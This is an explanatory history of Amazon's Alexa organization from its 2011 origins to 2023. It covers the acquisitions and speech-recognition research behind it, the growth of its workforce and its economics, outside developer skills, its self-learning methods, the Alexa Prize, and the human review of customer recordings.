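# Amazon's Alexa AI organization from the Echo launch in 2014 to 2023

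## The speech team that built the first Echo, 2011 to 2014

Amazon launched the voice assistant Alexa on November 6, 2014, inside the Echo, a cylindrical speaker with no screen or keyboard. Users ask Alexa aloud to play a song, set a timer or answer a question, and most of the computation happens in Amazon's data centers. Alexa began in 2011 as a small secret project. By 2019 about 10,000 Amazon employees worked on it, but when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the organization had nothing comparable ready. The founding team had set out to solve a narrower problem, getting a machine to act on a command spoken from across a room, and that problem shaped both the hiring and the software.

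### How Alexa handles a request

In a December 2019 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Alexa's head scientist, Rohit Prasad, used the request "play songs by the Stones" to explain the difficulties of the early years. The full request, "Alexa, play songs by the Stones," goes through four steps, which Prasad also described in a question-and-answer page for Amazon.

The first step is wake word detection, in which a neural network on the speaker checks the sound in the room for the word "Alexa". The speaker sends the audio that follows to the cloud only if the network finds a match. The detector has to distinguish "Alexa" from similar sounds, such as "Alec", "Alex" and "I like", and distinguish someone addressing Alexa from someone mentioning it ("I love my Alexa").

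In the cloud, automatic speech recognition converts the audio to the text "play songs by the Stones" and detects when the person has stopped talking. Natural-language understanding then determines what the person wants. In the early system, an intent classifier picked the type of action, in this case playing music, and an entity recognizer labeled "the Stones" as an artist's name. Both learned from examples, when many such systems still relied on handwritten grammar patterns. Amazon's team added fixed matching rules afterwards to correct the statistical models' mistakes.

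The software also had to work out which band a user meant, using evidence beyond the words themselves. Engineers call this problem entity resolution. "The Stones" could mean the Rolling Stones or, to a system with little information about music, Stone Temple Pilots. Prasad credited "great assets" at Amazon but did not list them. As a music seller, Amazon would at least have had a catalog to match names against and sales figures to rank the candidates. The team wanted the software to resolve at least 90% of such cases by itself. In the rest, Alexa could ask a question or say it had not understood.

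Finally, speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, turns a written reply into sound, and the music starts. Errors in one step affect the steps after it. If the recognizer returns "stores" for "Stones", even a perfect music catalog is of little help, which is one reason the team began with recognition.

### Assembling the team

Accounts of the project's start differ. Brad Stone, a Bloomberg journalist and the author of two books on Amazon, traces it to Jeff Bezos, the company's founder and its chief executive at the time. On WBUR's radio program *The Prime Effect* in May 2021, Stone described a meeting in late 2010 at which Bezos and an assistant, Greg Hart, sketched a voice computer that would use Amazon's cloud. The sketch already had a mute button, and it raised the problem of joining a wireless network without a keyboard. Hart then took charge of the project. A Bloomberg article by Joshua Brustein,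 excerpted in the Six Colors blog post *The story behind the Amazon Echo*, treats the Echo as an offshoot of Project C, a secret augmented reality effort from which many early Echo employees came. The accounts are compatible if the idea came from Bezos and some of the staff came from Project C.

The staff from both sources knew little about speech. Janet Slifka, a speech scientist who joined in 2012, told WBUR that Amazon would probably not have been on a list of companies then working on language understanding. So Amazon bought companies that had the expertise.

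The speech team started with Yap, a firm from Charlotte, North Carolina, that turned voicemail into text. Boulton (2011) reported in *Amazon Buys Yap, Joining Apple, Google in Speech Recognition* that Dion Acquisition Sub, a company that shared an address with an Amazon building in Seattle, had bought Yap on September 8, 2011. Amazon had not announced the deal, and the Los Angeles Times (2011) could not reach its officials for comment after a local blog found the securities filing.

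Amazon gained mainly people from Yap. Jeff Adams, Yap's head of research, had worked for many years on the dictation program Dragon, according to the interview *Jeff Adams Led the Team That Built Amazon Alexa* (2017). Amazon flew Adams and his engineers to its headquarters and waited until they arrived to tell them it wanted a speaker that people could talk to from anywhere in a room. "My first response was, 'I'm sorry, it can't be done,'" Adams recalled in *Alexa* (2019), an article in the project management magazine PM Network. Amazon told him to spend whatever it took.

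The Echo's question answering came from Evi, a company in Cambridge, England, that William Tunstall-Pedoe had founded in 2005 as True Knowledge. Its smartphone app launched in January 2012 and gained over a million users within four months. Amazon bought the company that October, when it had about 30 staff, for a reported $26 million, according to Business Insider's *William Tunstall-Pedoe*. Amazon kept the project so secret that Tunstall-Pedoe learned the full plan only after the sale. He later demonstrated an Echo by asking who was president when Barack Obama was a teenager, a question Evi had used in screenshots of its app. To answer it, the software has to work out when Obama was a teenager and match those years to presidential terms.

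Ivona, a Polish company, supplied the technology for Alexa's voice. Amazon (2013) announced the purchase on January 24, 2013, this time openly, since Ivona's text-to-speech software already ran on Kindle Fire tablets. Ivona offered 44 voices in 17 languages. According to Stone, Bezos micromanaged the choice of Alexa's voice.

Echo devices "incorporate" technology that William Tunstall-Pedoe helped develop, according to Fortune (2022). The Royal Academy of Engineering's *William Tunstall-Pedoe FREng* goes further, calling Evi's software "the basis for Amazon's Alexa technology", and a common account is that Alexa was developed largely from Evi and Ivona. Prasad's history of the project supports Fortune's more limited claim. The obstacles he describes before launch were detecting the wake word and recognizing speech at a distance, understanding requests across many subjects, and resolving names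 such as "the Stones". Evi's technology is relevant to some of these problems, but Ivona's is relevant to none.

Prasad led much of the work he describes and may have had reason to put it at the center. But Tunstall-Pedoe, who had good reason to stress Evi's contribution, told Business Insider that making speech work from a distance was "really hard" and that Amazon had done it very well. He could not say how Amazon had built Evi's software into Alexa, so the exact size of Evi's contribution is unknown. "Largely" still seems too strong, because Evi and Ivona gave the Echo many of its factual answers and its voice, while its ability to understand a command from across a room came mostly from the team Amazon built around Yap's engineers and its own hires.

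Prasad was one of those hires. He grew up in Ranchi, India, and in 1999 earned a master's degree in electrical engineering at the Illinois Institute of Technology, where he worked on compressing speech for wireless use. According to the podcast page *Rohit Prasad Amazon VP and Head Scientist for Alexa AI*, he then spent nearly 14 years at BBN, a research company that the defense contractor Raytheon later acquired, working mostly on government-funded speech projects. One of his last projects there was a handheld phone that translated speech between two languages. BBN's chief scientist, John Makhoul, explained in Illinois Tech Magazine's *Alexa, Challenge Me* that the phone ran six components at once, for recognition, translation and synthesis in each language. This was good preparation for Alexa, which also used a chain of models. Prasad joined Amazon in April 2013 as director of machine learning.

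The speech recognition team then had six people, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, and ten by his first meeting. He said nine of the ten thought the task impossible, then corrected himself to say that one colleague was "semi-optimistic" and the other eight wanted to ask management for a different problem, such as recognizing speech in customer service calls. He was recalling events from more than six years earlier, and in his account he is the one real believer in a project that succeeded. Adams's "it can't be done" does independently support the general skepticism he described.

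PM Network reports that Adams assembled a team of 60 speech and language scientists and engineers, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of six. Adams may have been counting the language specialists too, or a later and larger team. The figure of six probably refers to one group in the spring of 2013, not everyone working on the Echo.

### Recognizing speech from across a room

When someone dictates into a phone, the microphone is close enough that their voice drowns out most other sound. A voice from across a room is weaker when it reaches the microphone, and it reflects off walls and furniture. Adams said that the microphone picks up eight or nine copies of each sound at different delays, so the end of one syllable smears over the start of the next. The microphone may also pick up a television, music or a second conversation. Researchers call this problem far-field speech recognition,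 and people in the research world Prasad came from had considered it unsolvable.

A neural network learns to handle such conditions from recordings made in them, and almost none existed. Amazon later used its customers' speech for this, but in 2013 the Echo had no customers yet. Employees, including Bezos, took prototypes home, but this produced too little data.

Slifka responded with a program known internally as AMPED. The team rented houses and apartments, at first around Boston, and paid a steady stream of people to read from a script while prototypes hidden under cloth recorded them. The readers did not know what the recordings were for. Slifka told WBUR that a laboratory studio would not have been good enough, because real rooms "can be quite quirky". Adams remembered spending a year collecting speech across the country from temporary workers who had different accents and read at various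 distances from the microphone. By 2014, according to Stone, the program had multiplied Amazon's store of speech data by 10,000. People read from a script differently than they ask for something, but the microphones also caught a good deal of unscripted and frustrated speech.

Amazon studied conversation with the Echo through "Wizard of Oz" tests, according to a Business Insider article by Eugene Kim quoted in Six Colors' *The inside story on the Amazon Echo* (2016). A hidden employee in another room typed the Echo's replies to a test subject, often without the subject's knowledge. This let the team try out a responsive assistant before it had the software to run one.

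Prasad said that the new recordings and deep learning together cut the team's error rate by a factor of five within six months of having the data, and that he then became convinced the product would work. He gave no starting figure, so the rate could have fallen from 50 wrong words in a hundred to 10, or from 25 to 5, and a customer would notice the difference between 10 errors and 5. The figure also combines the effects of the recordings and deep learning, so it can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

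### Training on many graphics processors

More recordings meant longer training. A speech network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly runs recordings through the network, computes how each weight should change to reduce the errors (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly. Graphics processors, or GPUs, do this arithmetic quickly. To train faster still, engineers give each of many GPUs a copy of the network and a share of the recordings. The copies must constantly exchange their changes, or their weights diverge. With ten million weights at four bytes each, every machine has to send 40 megabytes for a single full exchange, and the connection between machines soon limits training speed.

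Prasad spoke of early work at Amazon on distributed GPU training as an important factor in the Echo's recognition. The published method is by Nikko Strom, an Amazon speech scientist. Strom (2015), in *Scalable distributed DNN training using commodity GPU cloud computing*, cut the traffic by letting each weight update at its own rate. Each machine keeps a running total *r* for every weight and adds each newly computed change *g* to it:

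*r* ← *r* + *g*

The machine sends nothing about a weight while the running total *r* stays between −τ and +τ, where τ is a threshold the engineers choose. Once the total passes the threshold, the machine sends a short message with the weight's position and the direction of the change. All the copies then move the weight by the fixed amount τ, and the sender subtracts that amount from its total and keeps the rest, so small changes are delayed but not lost. If τ is 1 and a weight gathers a change of 0.4 in each round, the total goes to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2. The machine sends a message only in the third round and keeps the remaining 0.2 for later.

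Few weights cross the threshold in any one round, so most of the traffic disappears. Strom measured a roughly thousandfold reduction in communication on a typical speech recognition network, with no loss of accuracy and no slower convergence. Training time cannot shrink by the same factor, because the GPUs must still do the arithmetic. But the method made it practical to divide that work among many more GPUs, on ordinary cloud machines of the kind Amazon already rented out. Amazon kept using the idea. *Two Tiered Distributed Training Algorithm for Acoustic Modeling*, by Ladkat, Rybakov and colleagues including Strom, later combined it with a technique that averages the models of several groups of machines.

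### The launch

Amazon had hoped to finish in nine months, but the work took three years, and PM Network puts the budget for the voice technology alone at more than $200 million. According to Stone, Bezos wanted a conversational assistant like the computer in *Star Trek*, while the engineers and marketers wanted a music player because they worried about releasing something impractical. The two sides eventually compromised.

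The Echo went on sale by invitation only on November 6, 2014, at $199, or $99 for Amazon Prime subscribers (Lorenzetti, 2014, *Forget Siri, Amazon now brings you Alexa*). Prasad counted 13 domains, or subject areas that Alexa could handle, at launch. They included music, timers, and information such as the weather. Control of lights and other household devices came later. Thirteen was a lot for the time. In 2013, software could understand requests within one narrow subject, but each added domain gave it another way to misinterpret a sentence.

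Few reviewers could get an Echo. CNet found one on eBay and complained that, beyond the weather and a dictionary, it seemed to draw only on Wikipedia and a few other sources. TechCrunch called the device "a tad baffling, but also intriguing", and people made parody videos about a talking cylinder with no purpose, GeekWire (2019) recalled. Slifka remembered that some early customers asked what the Echo was and why they would want it, but quickly came to like it. Ahmed Bouzid, a former head of product on the project, told PM Network that by June 2015 it was clear the Echo would succeed.

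## How the Alexa workforce grew to 10,000, 2015 to 2019

Early on, Alexa's leaders met Bezos to report their progress and ask for more engineers. They were adding new subjects to Alexa, but too slowly for him. Dave Limp, the senior vice president who ran Amazon's devices business, recalled in Pressman's *Alexa Turns 5* (2019) that the team was "moving fast but not fast enough". Bezos wanted to open Alexa to outside developers, as the company had done with its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services. Amazon opened Alexa to them in 2015. Its own Alexa workforce still grew about tenfold between mid-2016 and late 2018, although outsiders' work could in principle have taken the place of hiring.

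### What the headcounts covered

The evidence for that growth is a few remarks by executives, mostly at public events. Bezos told a conference on May 31, 2016, that Amazon had more than 1,000 employees on Alexa, according to *Amazon Alexa Headcount Surpasses 10,000 Employees*. On July 12, Limp spoke of a "thousand-plus people" in Fortune's interview *The Exec Behind Amazon’s Alexa* (2016). On September 27, 2017, he put the number at more than 5,000. He told a Wall Street Journal conference on November 13, 2018, that more than 10,000 people worked on Alexa and the Echo, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon has a huge team dedicated to enhancing Alexa and Echo*. Steve Rabuchin, a vice president for Alexa, confirmed the 2018 figure to Business Insider in January 2019.

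Amazon therefore added about 4,000 people in the 484 days between Bezos's statement and Limp's second one, or roughly 8 a day, and about 5,000 in the next 412 days, or 12 a day. Both rates are rough, partly because the scope of the totals changed. Quartz describes the 2016 figure as covering Alexa and the Echo, and the 2017 figure as covering Alexa alone. If Limp left out the Echo's hardware staff in 2017 and counted them in 2018, that change explains some of the apparent acceleration. The safer estimate is about 10 people a day over two and a half years, based on the first and last totals, which both cover Alexa and the Echo. All these rates are net figures that leave out replacements for people who left and include staff who moved from other parts of Amazon, as Vanian (2017) pointed out in *Amazon Has a Stunning Number of People Working on Alexa*.

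Press reports sometimes called the whole group engineers, but the totals also included product staff and many others. Rabuchin gave no breakdown of the 10,000, but he mentioned a team that labeled data for the machine learning models, another that added facts to the database behind Alexa's answers ("a lot of people", he said), and a third that worked on Alexa's personality.

Amazon gave no figure for scientists alone, and the closest evidence comes from its job advertisements. MIT Technology Review (2017) found that in August 2017 the company listed 1,100 open Alexa jobs in a dozen departments, of which 215, about one in five, were for machine learning specialists. Vacancies are a poor guide to existing staff, since a company may advertise longest for the specialists it finds hardest to hire, but these do suggest that scientists were a minority of the 10,000.

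By November 2018 the number of Alexa openings had doubled to about 2,200, four-fifths of them in the United States. Apple had 195 openings that mentioned its voice assistant, Siri, and Microsoft had 123 that mentioned Cortana. Both companies may have advertised relevant jobs without naming the assistant, but the gap is wide enough that Amazon was almost certainly recruiting harder.

### Who ran Alexa

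Limp's division, Devices and Services, made the Kindle, Fire tablets, Fire TV and the Echo. Within it, Mike George led Alexa and the Echo from January 2016 until he retired in July 2017, according to GeekWire. His successor, Tom Taylor, had run Amazon's payments business and its service for storing and shipping other sellers' goods. Taylor was in charge of the teams that built Echo devices and of the tools for outside developers, according to MIT Solve's *Tom Taylor*. Toni Reid, a vice president, ran the Alexa Experience group, which was responsible for Alexa's personality, customers' trust and their awareness of its features, according to FOSI's *Toni Reid*.

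It is unclear how Limp and Taylor divided responsibility for Alexa. Both were senior vice presidents and members of the S-team, the group of senior executives who ran Amazon with Bezos. Fortune described Limp as overseeing Alexa, while Pressman described Taylor as heading it. They could both be right if Taylor ran Alexa day to day under Limp's general oversight. But when George left, Amazon moved another of his businesses, its app store, into Limp's division, which suggests that not everything George ran had already been there.

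Prasad became vice president and head scientist of Alexa AI in 2016, three years after joining the company, according to *Rohit Prasad Amazon VP and Head Scientist for Alexa AI*. In December 2019 he joined the S-team, which then grew to 22 members and met regularly with Bezos, GeekWire reported. He was still a vice president, a rank below Limp and Taylor, and became a senior vice president in July 2021. It is uncertain whom he reported to. The Seattle Times' *Meet Amazon's 'S Team'* (2020) gives the members' titles but not their managers, and notes that some did not report to Bezos.

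The scientists worked mainly in Seattle, in Sunnyvale, California, and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, close to Prasad's former employer, BBN. Spyros Matsoukas, one of his colleagues from BBN, became a senior principal scientist for Alexa, and Ravi Jain joined as a vice president of machine learning. Amazon also recruited for Alexa in Tempe, Arizona, and in Gdansk, Poland. In May 2017 Reuters reported that Amazon was opening a new Alexa laboratory in Britain, where it had bought Evi.

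### Selling the Echo at cost

Amazon did not expect speaker sales to pay for this workforce. In his 2016 interview Limp said the company sold its hardware "effectively at cost". He argued that Amazon should make nothing from the sale if a customer disliked an Echo and put it in a drawer. It would earn a small profit each time someone who kept using the device bought something, such as an audiobook, a Kindle book or household goods. He cited the Kindle as a precedent, since owners of the first model were still buying books for it. On this reasoning, work that made people use Alexa more was a sound investment, but the rest of Amazon had to fund it until customers made those purchases.

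Amazon's prices fit Limp's description. Dumaine (2018) reported in *It Might Get Loud* that the company had sold the Echo at breakeven or less. During the 2017 holidays it sold the Echo Dot, a smaller speaker, for $29, less than the research firm ABI's estimate of what the parts cost. MIT Technology Review wrote in 2017 that Amazon made money on the devices. That may have been true of some expensive models, but Limp's and ABI's evidence is better because Limp ran the business and ABI had priced the components.

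Evidence of purchases was harder to find. In July 2016, about a week after Amazon had broadly enabled voice shopping, Limp said it was too early to judge, though he did see a lift in audiobooks. Two years later Amazon still would not tell Dumaine how many Echo owners shopped with the device. A survey of book buyers by the Codex Group, a consulting firm, found that 8% used the Echo to buy a book and 13% to listen to audiobooks. Reordering batteries by voice is simple because Amazon has a record of what the customer bought last time, but one analyst told Dumaine that buying a new coffee cup is harder because the customer has to describe it to a speaker.

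OC&C Strategy Consultants predicted that voice shopping would grow from $2 billion a year to $40 billion by 2022. In a 2018 earnings statement quoted by Retail Dive, Bezos wrote that Alexa had beaten Amazon's optimistic projections and that investors should "expect us to double down". Keith Anderson of the analytics firm Profitero told Retail Dive that, with such heavy discounts, device sales alone could not be enough to excite Amazon.

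Amazon also had a lead to protect. The research firm eMarketer forecast that Amazon would have 71% of the American market for voice-controlled speakers in 2017, but by late 2018 Google had recently outsold it worldwide. Google and Apple also controlled the software on nearly all phones, where their own assistants were preinstalled, while people had to download and open the Alexa app. This gave Amazon reasons to keep hiring before it could show that Alexa's users bought more. In November 2022, a Fortune writer reported using the household's Echo only for music, timers and package alerts, none of which regularly earned Amazon money.

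### New devices, languages and requests

In 2017 MIT Technology Review asked Prasad why he needed so many people and when his research team would be complete. He said that progress on one problem opened up others. For example, a customer might ask for the name of Adele's first album and then say "Play it." Once Alexa could follow that, people would ask when the album came out and how many copies it had sold before saying "Play it," and Alexa had to recognize that "it" still meant the album. By 2017 it could do so some of the time.

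Each kind of device added its own difficulties. The Echo Dot, a speaker the size of a hockey puck that analysts believed was the best-selling Echo, was the simplest. The Echo Show, which Amazon launched in the spring of 2017 for $230, had a screen for products, song lyrics and pictures from security cameras, so a request to play something might now mean a film as well as an album. Prasad wrote in Amazon Science's *Alexa at five* (2019) that the scientists used the type of device as one clue to what a customer wanted. By then Amazon was also putting Alexa into earbuds, glasses and cars. People on the move can lose their connection to the cloud, so the scientists were studying how to compress the models enough to run on the device.

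Supporting more languages multiplied the work further, because speech recognition, language understanding and speech synthesis all depend on the language, and an improvement in one variant did not automatically carry over to the others. By November 2019 Alexa was available in 15 language variants, with British English counted separately. A new training method had made the speech recognizer more accurate in British English that year, and the team was still working to apply it to the other variants.

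Amazon created some of the new teams in response to how customers used their Echoes. When it noticed that many people used them as timers, it appointed a team leader for timers, according to Tech Insider's *Amazon is so dedicated to Echo it has 5,000 people working on* (2017). Rob Pulciani, Alexa's general manager, looked at the most common requests at least once a week. In the spring of 2017 he saw that "Alexa, help me relax" was becoming more common, and within weeks his colleagues had adjusted the software so that new owners could quickly find recordings of birdsong and waves. An organization that assigns people this way tends to grow as customers find more uses for its product, even when the underlying science stays the same.

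### Opening Alexa to outside developers

Amazon opened Alexa to outsiders through two free sets of tools. The Alexa Voice Service lets manufacturers build Alexa into their own products, from cars to thermostats. The Alexa Skills Kit lets developers create add-ons called skills. Developers write a small amount of code to link Alexa to their own service and need no expertise in speech. When a customer says "Alexa, ask Uber to order me a car," Amazon's software recognizes the words, identifies the skill and passes the request to Uber.

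This made skills easy to produce. Limp counted more than 1,500 in July 2016. There were 15,000 in the United States alone by the end of June 2017, and Prasad gave a worldwide total of more than 100,000 in November 2019. These totals are a poor measure of what Alexa could usefully do, since a developer could build a simple skill in about an hour, and MIT Technology Review found 48 that insulted the listener.

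At first, customers had to call each skill by name, and as the catalog grew into the thousands, few people could remember all the names. Prasad's scientists therefore worked on software that could take a plain request, such as "Alexa, get me a ride to the airport," and pick a suitable skill based on the customer's situation and past use. By November 2019 this worked for several thousand skills, a small part of the total. Amazon had reported a year earlier that Prasad put "competence", meaning new skills and better performance on existing ones, first among five areas of Alexa research.

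Combining skills was even harder. Opening Alexa to outsiders had greatly increased the number of tasks it could do, but customers still did much of the work of connecting them. Someone planning an evening out had to use one skill to find a film, another to find a restaurant near the theater and a third to get a ride, and make sure the times and places matched. In 2019 Amazon demonstrated software that coordinated these steps, but it had not yet released it to customers. Limp had said in 2016 that the goal was to make talking to Alexa like talking to another person, and that this would take a long time.

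In October 2018 Dumaine put Alexa's traffic at 130 million questions a day, or about 910 million a week. Thirteen months later Prasad wrote of "billions" of interactions a week, so use had at least doubled if both figures count the same thing. Alexa then had customers in more than 80 countries and could control over 85,000 smart-home products from more than 9,500 brands. Amazon also said that customers had bought more than 100 million Alexa-compatible devices, a total that includes products outside the Echo range. Total use was high, but use per device was modest. Dumaine counted about 47 million Echo devices sold by October 2018, or fewer than three questions a day for each one. In 2017 the most common requests were usually for music, news, weather, traffic and games.

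## How Alexa's research used customer data, 2015 to 2021

On November 6, 2019, the fifth anniversary of the Echo's launch, Prasad reported in Amazon Science that Alexa's errors in detecting the wake word and in recognizing speech had both fallen fourfold. Errors in language understanding had fallen threefold, even though Alexa was handling a much wider range of requests. The gap in naturalness between Alexa's voice and human speech had shrunk by 80% in tests where listeners scored several versions of the same recording.

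These figures compare Alexa only with its own past performance, and Prasad gave no starting points for them or for the fivefold gain before the Echo's launch. He also did not describe the test recordings, so results for children or people with strong accents could be much worse than the averages. Each figure covers one step in the process from wake word to spoken reply, so none measures how often customers got what they asked for.

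Prasad credited deep learning combined with Amazon's data and computing power. Customers supplied plenty of data, but most of it was unlabeled. In ordinary training, people transcribe a recording or mark what the speaker wanted, and the model learns from their answers. People could not label billions of requests a week, so Alexa's scientists looked for ways to train models with fewer labels.

### A million hours of unlabeled speech

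*Lessons from Building Acoustic Models with a Million Hours of Speech* (Parthasarathi and Strom, 2019) describes a speech recognizer trained on a million hours of unlabeled American English speech from Alexa devices. People had labeled only a separate 7,000 hours. The researchers used two neural networks, a "teacher" and a "student".

The researchers first trained the teacher model on the labeled speech. It had 78 million weights and processed each recording both forwards and backwards, so the end of a word could help it identify the beginning. This made it accurate but impractical for a live assistant, which has to start processing speech before the speaker has finished. The student model had 24 million weights and used less than a tenth of a second of upcoming sound.

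The teacher then processed the unlabeled recordings. For each short slice of sound, it gave a probability for each of 3,183 possible fragments of speech. The student learned to reproduce these probabilities by minimizing

*L* = −Σ *p*(*s*) log *q*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the teacher's probability for fragment *s*, *q*(*s*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all the fragments. If the teacher gives one fragment 70% and another 30%, *L* is smallest when the student does the same. The student therefore learns less from a doubtful guess than from a confident one, and the researchers did not filter out noisy recordings. To save storage, they kept only the teacher's 20 highest values for each slice.

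The student model also trained on the labeled speech at intervals, and its last round of training used only labeled speech. The finished model made 11.6% fewer word errors than a network of the same design trained only on the 7,000 labeled hours. The reduction was 13% for non-native speakers and 6.7% for the clearest recordings. In a test room with five device positions, it ranged from 9.8% at the easiest position to 22.2% at one of the harder ones. The extra data thus helped most with the far-field problem that had worried the original Echo team.

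Still, an 11.6% improvement is small next to the fourfold reduction that Prasad reported. Cutting errors to a quarter would take about eleven successive gains of that size. More data also brought diminishing returns. In an earlier trial with 100,000 hours of speech, the student made 7.8% fewer errors than a basic model trained on labeled data, and with ten times as much speech the figure rose to 13.7%. Both results predate the last round of training.

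Computing capacity also limited training. Strom's method of reducing traffic between GPUs worked well with up to 16 GPUs but became less efficient with more. To train on the million hours, the researchers used 64 GPUs and a technique that exchanges updates less often, accepting some loss of accuracy in return for speed. In the 100,000-hour trial, the same student model had gained 10.8% with Strom's method.

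### Learning from customers who rephrase

Better speech recognition could not fix every failure. For example, "Play Sirius XM Chill" used to fail, but some customers discovered that asking for the same radio station by its channel number, 53, worked. Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, built a system that found such successful rewordings in Alexa's logs and applied them to other customers' requests.

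The system took three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, in which each request came within 45 seconds of the one before. It marked a session as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off with a command such as "stop", or gave up after Alexa could not find something. It counted all other sessions as successes. To group requests that meant the same thing, it replaced the customer's words with Alexa's interpretation of them, such as "play music, album: Despicable Me".

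It then counted how often each interpretation led to another, to success or to failure. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. For a failing request *s* and a possible replacement *t*, the system calculated

score(*t*) = P(success | *t*) × Σ P*ₙ*(*t* | *s*)

where P*ₙ*(*t* | *s*) is the probability that a customer who starts with *s* reaches *t* after *n* steps. A replacement scores well if many customers end up trying it and it usually works for them.

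Suppose that 100 customers say "play Sirius XM Chill". Ten get what they want, 20 give up, and 50 then ask for channel 53. The other 20 try different wording, and half of them then ask for channel 53. The probability of reaching channel 53 is therefore 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.6. If that request works 90% of the time, its score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, against 0.10 for the original wording, so the system rewrites the request to ask for channel 53. It leaves a request unchanged when the original wording has the highest score.

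Amazon stored the rewrites in a table and updated it every day. When a customer said "play Sirius XM Chill", the software replaced the text with the version that worked before passing it on for interpretation. It did not ask the customer to confirm, because asking would itself have been annoying. As a result, a customer who got a bad rewrite heard the wrong thing without knowing why. For example, the system turned "play Carter Five by Lil Wayne" into a request for *Carter Four*, and "play swaggy playlist" into "shuffle my songs". A separate check removed rewrites that did significantly worse than the original wording.

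Annotators judged 93.4% of a sample of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate, compared with 55.2% for a neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests and tested on the same sample. In a live test of more than two weeks, Ponnusamy and colleagues found over 30% fewer failures among customers who got the rewrites than among those who did not. That reduction applies to the requests the system rewrote, not to all Alexa requests. Three months after the release, 11.8 rewrites were significantly better than the original wording for every one that was significantly worse.

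Prasad wrote that Alexa was correcting "millions of defects per week" with this method and occasional questions to customers. Alexa handled billions of interactions a week, so that was probably less than 1% of the total. But these requests would otherwise have kept failing, and fixing them required no new labels.

The method's weakness is that it counts customers as satisfied if they don't object, even when they are just putting up with the wrong song. Rewriting requests also changes the data used for later training, because customers' reactions then depend on the rewrite as well as on what they said. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, found that this made the system worse over time, causing it to make unnecessary rewrites and miss necessary ones. Their revised version, which tracked how well each rewrite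 performed, reduced failures by up to 31%.

### Generating conversations for new skills

A new skill has no customers yet, so there are no rephrasings to learn from. Its developer traditionally had to write rules for every course a conversation might take. If a pizza skill offers 10 toppings, 5 crusts, 5 cheeses and 4 sizes, there are 4,500 possible pizzas with two different toppings. A customer can also give the details in any order or change them halfway through.

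Alexa Conversations replaced most of those rules with examples. The developer supplies a few sample dialogues, the wording of Alexa's replies and a description of the functions the skill can call, such as one that places an order. A simulator then generates more dialogues by having two programs talk to each other. One plays a customer with a fixed goal, based on the samples, and reveals it gradually. The other plays Alexa and simulates function calls that return made-up results. The simulated customer sometimes changes its request, for instance from a large pizza to a small one. Paid online workers can add other phrasings of the requests.

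*Alexa Conversations* (Acharya, Adhikari and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that turns about 10 sample dialogues into about 10,000 training dialogues. Prasad had spoken of a hundredfold expansion in 2019, so the simulator may have been producing more dialogues from each sample by 2021. Three models learn from these dialogues. One picks out names and values in the customer's words, such as a film title. Another chooses the next action, and the third fills in the details that the action needs. All three use the conversation so far, which lets them work out what a word like "it" refers to.

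The pizza skill needed seven sample dialogues. For a harder test, the researchers built a skill for booking cinema tickets from 35 samples and tried it on 50 dialogues they had collected with a hidden person playing Alexa. With the full simulator, the models were 52.8% more accurate at choosing an action with all its details correct than with a simpler simulator that varied only the wording of the samples. This too is a relative figure from a small test, and Acharya and colleagues described the accuracy itself only as "reasonably high".

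Some of the remaining mistakes came from requests with no clear right answer. One customer asked what was playing at Century Cinemas the next day and then for the showtimes of *Joker*. The software looked only at Century Cinemas, but the customer meant every cinema nearby. The researchers advised developers to supply samples showing which behavior they wanted. Alexa Conversations reduced the work of building a skill, but a developer still had to define each task in advance.

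### The Alexa Prize

Amazon turned to universities for help with casual conversation, which has no defined task. In September 2016 it announced the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million competition to build "socialbots" that could talk with people about popular topics for 20 minutes. The first team to meet the final target would win $1 million for its university. Amazon Science later explained that a bot had to score at least 4 out of 5 with a panel of judges and keep at least two-thirds of its conversations in the final coherent and engaging for 20 minutes.

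Alexa's customers tested the competing bots. Anyone who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of them, chosen at random and not identified by name. Alexa then asked the customer to rate, from one to five, how they felt about speaking with that bot again. Many people gave answers such as "three and a half", so Amazon changed the software to accept fractions. Each team received the ratings, comments and conversation text for its own bot, but no audio. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) reports that customers talked to the bots for more than 40,000 hours in the first year.

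At the end of the 2017 semifinals, the 15 bots had an average rating of 2.87, and half of all conversations lasted no more than 1 minute 35 seconds. The three finalists then improved, but about one in nine of their replies was still wrong, irrelevant or inappropriate when they entered the final.

Amazon announced that the University of Washington's Sounding Board had won the 2017 Alexa Prize, with a score of 3.17 from the judges and an average conversation of 10 minutes 22 seconds. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) explains that the judges listened while another person talked to each bot. That person had more reason to keep going than a customer at home, so the average length is a poor guide to ordinary use.

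No team had reached the goal by the end of the 2023 round. Emory University had the highest rating among winners with published scores, 3.81 in 2020, according to Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020). The 2021 winner, Alquist from the Czech Technical University, scored 3.28, but its conversations averaged 14 minutes 14 seconds, Amazon reported. Scores from different years are hard to compare because people's expectations changed. In *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) found lower ratings across the board in 2023 than in 2021, and thought that public experience of large language models had raised people's standards.

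The competition also rewarded work that had little to do with new science. Ram and colleagues found that designing a pleasant user experience took the least effort and brought the largest gains, and that teams that neglected it to concentrate on science did not rank highest. Until 2023, competitive bots relied heavily on dialogue written by people. Customer ratings showed the students which bots people liked, but a team could raise its rating by writing better material for one topic without getting closer to a bot that could discuss anything.

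### The people who listened to recordings

Even the methods that reduced labeling needed people. People labeled the 7,000 hours of speech that trained the teacher model, and Amazon sent annotators a weekly sample of Alexa's traffic to check the automatic rewrites. Few customers knew about this work until April 2019, when Bloomberg reported that thousands of employees and contractors around the world listened to Alexa recordings. Some reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a shift. The clips came with the customer's first name, an account number and the device's serial number.

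Amazon replied that it annotated only an extremely small sample and that the reviewers could not directly identify the speaker. Even a small share of Alexa's traffic is a lot of speech. At a billion requests a week, one in a thousand would be a million recordings a week.

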